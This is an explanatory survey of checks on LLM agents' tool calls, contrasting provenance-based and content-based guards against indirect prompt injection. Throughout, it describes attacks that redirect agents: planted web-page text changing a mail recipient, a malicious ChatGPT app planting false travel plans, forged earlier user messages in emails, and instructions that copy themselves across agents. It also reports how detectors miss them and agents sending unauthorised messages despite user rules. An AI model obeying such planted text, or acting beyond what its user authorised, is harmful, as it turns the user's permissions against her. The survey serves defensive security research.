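# Provenance checks and content checks on the actions of LLM agents

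## How an agent acts, and the kinds of check on its actions

An LLM agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task that a person sets in ordinary language. The tools are programs that read and send mail, open web pages, move money or run code, and they run with that person's permissions. Strangers write much of what the agent reads. When someone plants instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them, it acts in the user's name. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers have responded by placing checks between the model and its tools. Provenance checks are based on the recorded origin of an input or a value, whatever its wording, while content checks are based on the content of a text or an action.

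### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and an ordinary program, usually called the harness, acts on that text. The harness gives the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model then outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call (a tool's name and its arguments). If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context (the text it has received so far), and calls the model again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary to a file. This request leads to a search, some retrievals and a write to disk, in a sequence that no programmer specified in advance.

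A single example will serve from here on. A user asks her agent to summarise a certain web page and mail the summary to her colleague Ruth. Without interference the run goes like this:

1. The harness passes the request and the tool descriptions to the model.
2. The model outputs a call to the page-reading tool. The harness fetches the page and appends its text to the context.
3. The model outputs a call to the address book with the name "Ruth", and the harness appends her address.
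4. The model outputs a call to the mail tool with a recipient, a subject and a body, and the harness sends the mail.
5. The model tells the user that the summary has gone out.

Suppose the page's author has added a passage directing the agent to send the summary to another address. In the agent's context, this passage is text like any other. If the attack works, the mail call in step 4 contains the attacker's address. The call uses the right tool and its body is a good summary, so only the address is wrong. The address is an authority-bearing argument, meaning an argument that decides where an action goes or what the machine executes.

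The body is a summary of the page, so it has to come from the page, while the recipient should come from the user's request and her address book. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an email's recipient, which should trace back to the request or to earlier observations, and the message, which the agent may compose itself.

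The natural time to check a call is after the model has output it and before the harness runs it, when the arguments are fixed but the call has had no effect. She and colleagues put their check there, and it can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. To save effort, they don't check tools that only observe. That is sensible for most reading, but reading can sometimes also send data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which the user's conversations were sent out in the address of an invisible image that the application fetched.

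### What a check reads, and what decides

Checks on an agent's actions differ in the evidence they use and in what makes the decision. The evidence can be a value's origin or its content, and either ordinary code or a language model can make the decision. People often conflate these two distinctions, but working systems exist for all four combinations.

Invariant Labs publishes guardrails that use code to match pending tool calls against patterns. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that their coverage depends on the policy the user supplies. Llama Guard is a small language model trained to classify another model's inputs and outputs by hazard category. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes FIDES as a system that attaches trust and secrecy labels to values, and code checks the labels before a tool runs.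 ProvenanceGuard, by She and colleagues, prompts a language model to find evidence in the context that supports a proposed call.

| Evidence | Code decides | A language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Text-pattern rule (Invariant Labs' guardrails) | LLM judge (Llama Guard) |
| Origin | Label check (FIDES) | Model asked to trace origins (ProvenanceGuard) |

The mail to Ruth shows how the four kinds of check differ. A pattern rule could block all mail to addresses outside the company. That stops mail to the attacker's outside address, but it also stops legitimate mail if Ruth works for a partner firm, and it misses an attack that redirects the summary to the wrong person inside the company. An LLM judge given the user's request could detect that the request names Ruth but the mail is addressed to someone else. Without the request, the judge has little evidence for a decision, and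 if it also reads the page, it is exposed to the attacker's text.

A label check does not depend on wording. If the recipient carries the label "web page" and the policy forbids such recipients, the check blocks the call. This works only if the label stays attached when the model rewrites the text it receives. A model asked to trace origins might well find that the attacker's address came from the web page, but it would still have to decide whether a page should be allowed to supply a recipient. She and colleagues count the results of earlier tool calls as evidence, and they tested for misunderstood requests, not planted instructions.

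A deterministic check need not be provenance-based, although much of the best-known recent work is both. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate on every tool call that uses no model to reach its verdict, which is "a pure function of one string". This gate is deterministic, but it checks content, so it returns the same verdict whether the user typed the outside address herself or the address came from a planted passage.

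Some systems use both kinds of evidence without using a model to make the decision. *AGATE* (2026) checks origin by establishing whether an explicit grant covers the action and by relating what the agent observed to the fields it is about to send. It checks content by screening for known patterns of dangerous operations. In *NOMOS* (2026), code evaluates written rules over a store of facts. The store accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own turns, never from the agent's claims. If an agent picks up a false statement that the user approved a transfer, it therefore cannot satisfy a rule by repeating that statement.

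The choice of decider also affects how a check fails. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a probabilistic monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 0.01 chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. Real attempts resemble one another and are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates that repeated attempts raise the risk. A faulty rule in code gives the same wrong verdict on every try, so an attacker who finds the gap can use it at will, but an engineer can also reproduce the failure and fix it.

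Provenance evidence also varies in quality, depending on who made the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates records that the runtime logged, records that a model or a person inferred afterwards, and records that the agent declared about itself, and rates the last kind the weakest. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives that ranking some experimental support. Researchers prompted a model to name the sentences an answer came from, then gave the same model only those sentences and asked the question again. Roughly half of the provenance failed this test. The task was question answering over documents with no attacker present, so the result is a warning about the bottom-right cell of the table, not a measure of its security.

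### Older ideas from computer security

Most of these designs rest on ideas that predate language models by decades. In 1972 James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and protected resources and checks access against a policy. It must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the first requirement a design principle called complete mediation, which says that every access to every object must be checked for authority. They added that such a system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. This is difficult with an agent, because the harness can tell that a call came from the model, but the words that led to the call may have come from the user or from a page the agent read.

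*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the scheme to agents by treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown process. The model stays outside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The monitor is placed at the boundary where the agent accesses files, networks or stored state. The argument therefore covers harmful calls whatever their cause, including the model's own mistakes.

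Complete mediation has a poor record in practice. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, lists it among the principles that had "failed to thrive", and agents add new difficulties. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, count 15 paths by which an agent can act. A gateway, a proxy between the harness and its tool servers, checks only the calls that pass through it. By their derivation, five paths escape every control placed above the operating system's kernel. These include file or network operations that a tool performs directly inside the harness's process, and a background process that keeps running after the call that started it returns.

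A control in the kernel catches nearly everything, but its records carry no payload content. They might show that the user's machine opened a connection to a mail server, but not who the recipient was. A gateway has that information for the mail it handles, but it misses mail that leaves by another route. Toyoda and colleagues exercised only four of the 15 paths in their test workload, so the coverage claims for the other 11 are based on analysis. Still, the trade-off they describe applies to both provenance checks and content checks, since neither can assess an action it never receives.

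The redirected mail closely resembles the problem Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler with permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user gave it the name of a billing file in that directory as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate whether it was using its own permission or the user's. The web page's author is in the same position as the compiler's user, because he cannot send mail from her account but the agent can.

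One old remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may use the object it names. Naming an object without holding its ticket does not give access to it. An agent with a ticket only for mail to Ruth could read the planted passage but could not obey it. Much of the difficulty is then in issuing the right tickets, which a person or program must do based on one English sentence.

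Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 supplies the arithmetic for labels. The labels have an order, written ⊑, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that information may flow from *a* to *b*, and any two labels have a least upper bound, written *a* ⊔ *b*. If a program computes a value *v* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*v*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

and *v* may enter a destination with limit *m* only if label(*v*) ⊑ *m*.

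With just two labels, ordered trusted ⊑ untrusted, the least upper bound of the two is "untrusted", so a value with any untrusted input is itself untrusted. In the example, Ruth's address is trusted, while the page and the summary made from it are untrusted. If the limit is "trusted" for the recipient and "untrusted" for the body, the check allows the intended email and blocks the redirected one. Secrecy works the same way with public ⊑ secret. Anything computed from a secret is secret and may not flow to a public place.

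The classic weak spot is the implicit flow, in which information affects a decision without being copied. For example, the planted text might give no address but lead the model to pick a different Ruth from the address book. The recipient's address then comes from a trusted source, but the planted text determined which address the model chose, and a label that follows only copied data will not show this.

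Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity rules, which Narisetty and colleagues state in a form suited to agents, are stricter. A subject that reads data below its own integrity level drops to the level of that data, and a subject may not write above its level. The agent therefore drops when it reads the page in step 2, and from then on the monitor refuses every high-integrity action. This stops the attack, but it also stops the mail to Ruth that the user asked for, because sending mail is a high-integrity action whoever the recipient is. The agent can regain its level only through endorsement over a trusted channel, such as the user's confirmation. Applied to the agent as a whole, the rules give strong protection but cause a great many interruptions, which is a good reason to label individual values instead.

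### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

Comparing checks requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. For example, a check that refuses every call reduces the attack success rate to zero, but the agent then completes almost no legitimate tasks.

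Most of this literature uses the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 security cases. The benchmark measures utility without attacks, utility under attack, and the attack success rate. Under attack, a case counts towards utility only if the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects. If an agent mailed the summary to Ruth but also sent a copy to the attacker, the case would therefore count as a utility failure and a successful attack.

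Ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated environment afterwards to check whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the grader because a prompt injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the grader.

Their results come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the cases are still instructive. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the agent browses web pages and posts messages, much as in the example with Ruth. One of the simplest defences reduced attack success across the benchmark to 7.5%. The model chose the tools the task required before it read anything untrusted, and could use no others. This defence cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools chosen for the task, as in 17% of the cases. Mailing Ruth is such a case, because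 the user's request requires the mail tool.

Another Slack task is hard to handle with simple provenance rules. The user asks the agent to invite a colleague named Dora and mentions that her email address is on her website. The address is an authority-bearing argument that the agent has to get from a web page, so banning all recipients that come from web pages would lower utility.

A result from AgentDojo also depends on the attack used. Debenedetti and colleagues found large differences between four phrasings of the injection, and choosing the most effective one for each case raised success by a further 10%. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may do better still. A low attack success rate against a fixed set of injections is therefore an optimistic measure of the defence. The benchmark has also grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated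 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so results from different years may not be comparable.

Researchers still rely on it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) pairs it with a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer workflows and includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that treats every outside instruction as an attack will lose utility on tasks with such instructions.

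## Why text alone does not show what is an instruction or what is authorised

In the example with Ruth, the harness can distinguish the request the user typed from the passage planted in a web page, because it fetched the page itself. The model gets both as text in the same form, and so does any check that reads only the model's input. Several researchers have derived impossibility claims from this. The claims are narrower than they first sound, but they explain why so many defences keep some information outside the text.

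### One sequence of tokens

Before each call to the model, the harness joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the user's request and the tool results so far into one long text. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation. This process generates tool calls in the same way as any other text.

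Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that these markers are themselves tokens. Training rewards the model for obeying text marked as a system prompt over text marked as a tool result, and nothing else in the model enforces that ranking. A harness can reserve token IDs for its markers and never produce them from ordinary text, so a web page cannot contain an exact copy. The page can still imitate the style of a system message, and whether the model obeys it depends on what the model has learned.

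The same mixing happens inside the model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the first step of the computation, which replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a single table. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or the web page contained it. Later layers update the vector at each position *c* with a weighted sum over the other positions *j*:

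update(*c*) = Σ (trusted *j*) α(*c*, *j*) · *W* · *h*(*j*) + Σ (untrusted *j*) α(*c*, *j*) · *W* · *h*(*j*)

Here *h*(*j*) is the vector at position *j*, α is the weight the model gives it, and *W* is a learned matrix. An analyst can write the trusted and untrusted parts as two sums, but the model applies the same *W* to both and adds the results.

The later vectors may still carry traces of where a token came from. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the lowest error that any method can achieve in guessing the origin of a vector is

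error = ½ · (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of vector have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. With TV = 0.98, for example, the best possible guesser is wrong 1% of the time. For the raw token vectors some overlap is certain, because instructions and web pages share a vocabulary. For the later layers, which matter more, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their result therefore excludes only a zero error, and it leaves open how small training could make it.

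### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with databases. A website that builds queries by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language most databases use, can end up running commands the visitor typed. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's input. The database parses the query, which fixes its structure, and only then accepts the input as a value for the placeholder. The database can store that value or compare it with others, but cannot run it as a command.

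David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Database engines handle instructions and data differently, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce that difference, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such difference to enforce. David C thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and advises them to limit what a misled model can do.

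SQL has a formal grammar that gives each part of a query exactly one role, so a parser can tell commands from data. English has no such grammar. "Send Ruth the figures" is a command if the user types it and a report if a web page quotes somebody saying it. It becomes a command again if the user has told the agent to do what the page says. A developer can put the page inside a marked block, but the model still has to read the block to summarise it, and may follow instructions it finds there.

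Agents also need to take some instructions from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on a software project's website. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both to give a complete answer. Outside text changed the task, but nobody would call that an attack. Tool documentation also comes from outside, and its purpose is to change what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an injection by the provenance of the text that triggered the change and the scope of the change, neither of which a reader can determine from the text alone.

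The only parser in an agent is the harness, which splits the model's output into a tool name and arguments. A web page therefore cannot make the harness mistake the body of an email for the recipient. But the model chooses the recipient after reading everything, including the page, so the page can still influence that choice. A parameterised query avoids this problem because the visitor's input has no part in writing the query.

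### Measuring the separation

An LLM can mistake data for an instruction even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) describe an email assistant whose system prompt forbids it to act on requests found in emails. The user asks only for a summary, but in one email a colleague planning a team event asks for a confirmation, and the model calls the function that sends mail.

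To measure this, they treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request. The separation score is the average of

D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ),

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. The first term has the probe among the data, where the model should only process it, and the second has it among the instructions, where the model should carry it out. If a model simply joins its two inputs together, the outputs are the same and the score is zero.

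No one can compute this score directly because there are too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes that have a telltale answer, and they call this answer a witness. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely in a sentiment analysis, so if it appears in the output, the model probably answered the probe. The utility score is the share of all items where the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions. The practical separation score is the share of those items where the witness does not appear when the probe is among the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and 60 of those same 80 when they are among the data, its utility is 80% and its separation is 20/80, or 25%.

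The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 items. Zverev and colleagues ran it on nine models of the time, first with a plain prompt, then with the best of several prompts telling the model what to treat as data. They also fine-tuned the seven models whose weights they could change. Five of the nine show the range (all figures in per cent):

| Model | Separation: plain | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Utility: plain | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
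|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | – | 83.3 | 96.6 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |

Fine-tuning raised average separation from 37.5% to 95.5%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. GPT-4 with a good prompt did best overall, scoring above 95% on both measures, though it may have had an advantage because it had generated much of the test material. It still carried out hundreds of probes that it should only have processed. The plain scores probably make the models look worse than they were, because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's part of the prompt, and developers train models to do what users ask.

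These results are for 2024 models and are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the test. *SecOPD* (2026) adds a correction to the method, because a simple search for the witness can overstate how often a model followed the probe. The witness can occur inside a longer word, or the model may quote the probe without following it.

In the newest relevant measurement, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), an agent answering an email retrieved an older email that contained a planted instruction. The instruction was to do a harmless sum and pass the procedure on in the reply. That reply went to a second agent, whose own reply went to a third, with new numbers each time. With the model gpt-6-luna, 19 of 72 versions of the instruction led both later agents to do the sum, and with gpt-6.1-sol, none did. The difference is large, but the two models ran with different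 reasoning settings, and each version ran only once per model. A count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% even if the 72 versions were independent, which they weren't.

### Text that looks like a command

A rule that trusts text because it looks like a command is open to forgery by anyone who can write text. Bhattarai and Vu turn this into a theorem, which has three premises once the attacker's part is spelled out:

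1. Trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream of tokens.
2. The system decides whether a passage is a command or data using only its wording and the model's internal computation.
3. An attacker can choose the wording of the untrusted content.

They conclude that some attacker-written text has a nonzero probability of making the model behave as if the text were a trusted instruction. The same applies to a second model or a trained filter that reads the same stream.

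Most agents meet the first premise. The second depends on the agent's design and fails when ordinary code consults a record kept outside the model. Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof, which also assumes that the rule accepts at least some text as a command. An attacker cannot forge a command under a rule that treats all text as data, but an agent built on that rule would ignore its own user. The conclusion that an attack's chance of success is "above zero" is also weak, because it covers both one in two and one in a billion. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can lower attack rates, but they object that it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the text.

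They propose an alternative called channel-bound provenance metadata. Each segment of input carries an authenticated tag that records its origin, such as system policy, user instruction, retrieved document or tool output. A trusted component outside the model verifies the tag, and nothing written in the segment can change it. Processors already do something similar when they check a memory region's permissions to determine whether its bytes can be run as a program, rather than guessing from the bytes themselves.

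In the example with Ruth, the harness could tag the page's text as "web page" when it fetches the page. The tag would stay the same even if the page's author wrote that the text came from the user. But this doesn't make the model's output safe, because the tag applies only to the input. To check the recipient of the mail, the system also has to know which input the address came from, and the model's output doesn't record that.

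Pant and colleagues prove a related theorem about a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusals, tool use and memory, however the texts are encoded. They argue that no model with a shared stream and no enforced separation can guarantee this, because finite training cannot cover every way of encoding a meaning. The property is weaker than resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was encoded, would still have it. The theorem exempts systems in which an external policy engine decides on tool calls, so it is not evidence against checks placed between a model and its tools.

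### The same text with different permissions

The second argument would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. Suppose the web page is about a project that Ruth works on and gives an email address for her. The agent proposes to send the summary there, and a guard receives the user's request, the page and the proposed mail. The address may be Ruth's, or it may belong to the page's author, who has listed it under her name. The guard receives the same text in both cases, but the user authorised the mail only in the first.

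Xiao states the general result as a proposition. Let O(*w*) be the text that a guard can observe in situation *w*, and let A(*w*) be 1 if the action is authorised and 0 if not. If O(*w*₀) = O(*w*₁) but A(*w*₀) ≠ A(*w*₁), then no deterministic function of O is right in both situations, since it gives the same answer twice. Randomness does not help either. If the guard allows the mail with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* when the address is Ruth's and 1 − *p* when it isn't. Over an evenly weighted pair, its expected accuracy is

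½ · *p* + ½ · (1 − *p*) = ½.

A more capable guard would do no better on this pair. It might detect that the address looks odd, but the address looks just as odd when it is genuine.

A check's mediation gap is the difference between what it can observe and what it would need to know. Here the gap is one fact, which the user's address book may contain. If the guard can look up Ruth's address there, the two situations no longer look the same and the proposition does not apply. Xiao states that the result holds only where the guard's input leaves out a deciding fact. He also built 64 pairs of cases with identical text and opposite policies. A guard that always gave the same answer was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and one that consulted the policy was right in all 128. These numbers follow from how he built the pairs, so they illustrate the proposition but do not show how often such pairs occur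 in practice.

The figure of one half depends on the even weighting. If 99% of such mails were legitimate, a guard that allowed all of them would be right 99% of the time, and its errors would all be successful attacks. A guard can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary traffic without stopping any attacks.

In his main experiment, Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares an agent's reply with the records it retrieved and raises an alert if they overlap heavily, as they would if a planted instruction were copying itself. At its default threshold, it missed eight of the 19 gpt-6-luna replies that passed on a working instruction. It also flagged 70 of the same model's 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 in which the model had correctly quoted a record or reused a template as the user asked. With a threshold tuned to reduce false alerts, it caught one of the 19 and still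 flagged 15 legitimate replies. The classifier's inputs include the records and the reply but not the user's request, so it cannot detect whether the user asked for a quotation. It misses working instructions for a different reason, since an instruction can still work after it is reworded.

### Claims that the agent cannot verify

The third argument concerns how much it helps to give the guard more information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email need not contain anything like a planted command, and whether the agent should grant the refund depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that ignores all claims in outside text will refuse the refund even when it is.

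Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker can falsify any of these five facts, for example by forging an approval. He can also leave them unchanged and try to sway the agent's judgement, for instance by writing that an important client has been waiting for days.

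Formally, suppose an action is appropriate in one state of the world and inappropriate in another. In the second state, an attacker has produced the same claims without contradicting anything the agent has verified. The agent's observations are the same in both states, so any policy carries out the action with the same probability *p* in each. The probability of carrying out the attack is *p*, and the probability of blocking the legitimate action is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

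The algebra is the same as Xiao's, but the premise about what the agent observes is stronger. Here the observation already includes the conversation history, memory, tool outputs and the results of every verification the agent has run. Showing the guard more of the existing text therefore cannot distinguish the two states. That requires a new means of verification, such as asking the user, checking a digital signature or looking up the approval in the finance system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this removes the ambiguity for the claim being checked. They expect some claims always to remain ambiguous, because attackers can invent new contexts without limit while each verification method covers only some of them. This is a prediction, as the theorem does not show that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment.

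The two errors in this trade-off can also do very different amounts of harm. Say a share *q* of unverifiable claims of some type are false, a wrongly executed action does harm *L*, and a wrongly blocked one does harm *B*. Blocking then does less expected harm than executing whenever *q* · *L* > (1 − *q*) · *B*. A bank transfer would meet that condition even if false claims were rare, while a routine meeting confirmation might not. A developer can set a different policy for each type of action, but attackers will notice which claims get through and make more of them.

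Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran experiments, not all of which are relevant to the theorem. In 150 scenarios, an attacking model wrote and revised emails to get an assistant to send a reply that the user had not authorised. With claude-sonnet-4-6 as the assistant, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user, which the assistant took as a real instruction. The best emails, reused unchanged, worked on gpt-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on gemini-3-pro in 92.6%.

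This is strong evidence that models can be misled about who said what, but much of it supports Bhattarai and Vu's argument better than it supports the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable. The harness often had a record of where the text came from, such as a supposed user message that had arrived inside a stranger's email, but the assistant had no reliable way to use that information.

To test two prompt-injection detectors, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authorisation. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A better score was possible in principle because the wording did differ. However, the detectors had learned to look for other kinds of text, and they received only the email, without the user's instruction.

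Another of their experiments tested the effect of having the user supply the missing fact. An assistant received a colleague's email with two requests, one within the assistant's authority and one to send an outside contact a message that nobody had approved. Without an explicit rule, gpt-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, gpt-5.4 in 34% and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed her approval, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 never sent it, but gpt-5.2 still did in 12%. The rule was in gpt-5.2's context each time, so a model can have the fact it needs and still not act on it.

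### What a permission check can settle

OpenAI's ChatGPT Apps platform lets outside developers run apps inside a ChatGPT conversation, and it had 888 apps by May 2026. All the apps a user connects share one context with the user and each other. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) describe this context as flat and untagged, meaning it holds no reliable record of which app wrote what.

The attack used two apps, a malicious one that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that searches for hotels. When a user asked for sights near Tokyo, the malicious app returned a proper list but also used a documented function to write a false statement about her travel plans into the shared context. When she later asked for hotels, the model had the hotel app search in Osaka. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, one only after rewording. The results give success or failure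 for each model, with no rates, and the tests used only the researchers' own apps and accounts.

The role a platform assigns to a piece of text can differ from the role of whoever wrote it. Five of the models received the injected text as tool output, but GPT 5.2 Thinking received it in the user role. Two undocumented settings could give the text the level of a system message and hide it from the on-screen conversation.

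Wang and colleagues compare ChatGPT's app platform with Android. When one Android app requests data from another, the operating system looks up whether the first app has permission. It doesn't read the data, so nothing in the data can affect the decision. If ChatGPT gave each app a separate context and checked whatever came back, code could still determine whether one app may call another. But ChatGPT would also have to predict how a returned paragraph will affect the model that reads it, which it can't look up in a table. For example, a remark that the user prefers Osaka may be a helpful note or an attack. A language model would have to read the paragraph to judge it, which would expose that model to the same attack.

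Wang and colleagues conclude that some risk will remain under any known technique, citing theoretical work on the limits of training. Their own tests also show that training helps. When the same kind of planted text reached GPT 5.5 Thinking through another channel, the model resisted every variant they tried.

The difficulty also depends on how much free text an app may return. If the hotel app could return only names, prices and a city from a fixed list, code could compare the city with the one the user asked for. Wang and colleagues suggest a less strict approach for future work, in which apps declare in advance what their results are for. A permission check alone would not have stopped the Osaka search, because the user had asked for hotels and the hotel app was allowed to run. Only the city was wrong, and it came from an app she had asked about tourist sights.

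## Checks that judge what a text or an action says

A person reading the ChatGPT conversation about Tokyo would have questioned the search for hotels in Osaka. Content checks try to automate that kind of judgment. Developers can mark untrusted text before the model reads it, train the model to give that text less weight, scan incoming text with a separate classifier, or have a language model compare a proposed action with the user's task.

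### Marking untrusted passages

The least demanding of these methods alters the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the rest of its input. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a special symbol at each end of the passage. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the passage, for example in place of every space. Encoding rewrites the whole passage in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode. In each case the system prompt includes an explanation of the marking and an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text.

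In spotlighting, the harness uses provenance to mark which text came from outside, but the marks are only text and no code enforces them.

Hines and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword, which made successes easy to count. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding lowered them badly because GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for more capable models such as GPT-4.

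These were simple attacks on models from 2023, and Hines and colleagues note that an attacker who learns the system prompt can insert their own delimiters. In a later Google DeepMind study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the harness inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The researchers found that this helps mainly by breaking planted instructions into unusual tokens, which makes the model less likely to act on them. If so, marking works more by making the text harder to read as a command than by helping the model understand where it came from. The protection would then depend on how a language splits into tokens, and the researchers expect it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

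Microsoft still uses spotlighting, but as one layer among several, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Training a model to rank its sources

A marker is more useful if the model has been trained how to respond to it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict with them or are unrelated to them, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

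To teach the first behaviour, Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They trained the model to give the same answer it would give to the whole request. To teach the second, they trained it to answer as if it had never received the lower-ranked instruction. They used another model, rewarded for confusing the model being trained, to write the injections for search results. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Its robustness to jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused harmless requests more often.

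Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem for web pages and tool results by treating every instruction in them as one to ignore. This works for the passage planted in the page about Ruth's project, but it fails when a user asks an agent to complete her to-do list, because the list is a tool result that consists of instructions.

Early models trained this way were also still vulnerable to attacks. OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which existing attacks on that model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success.

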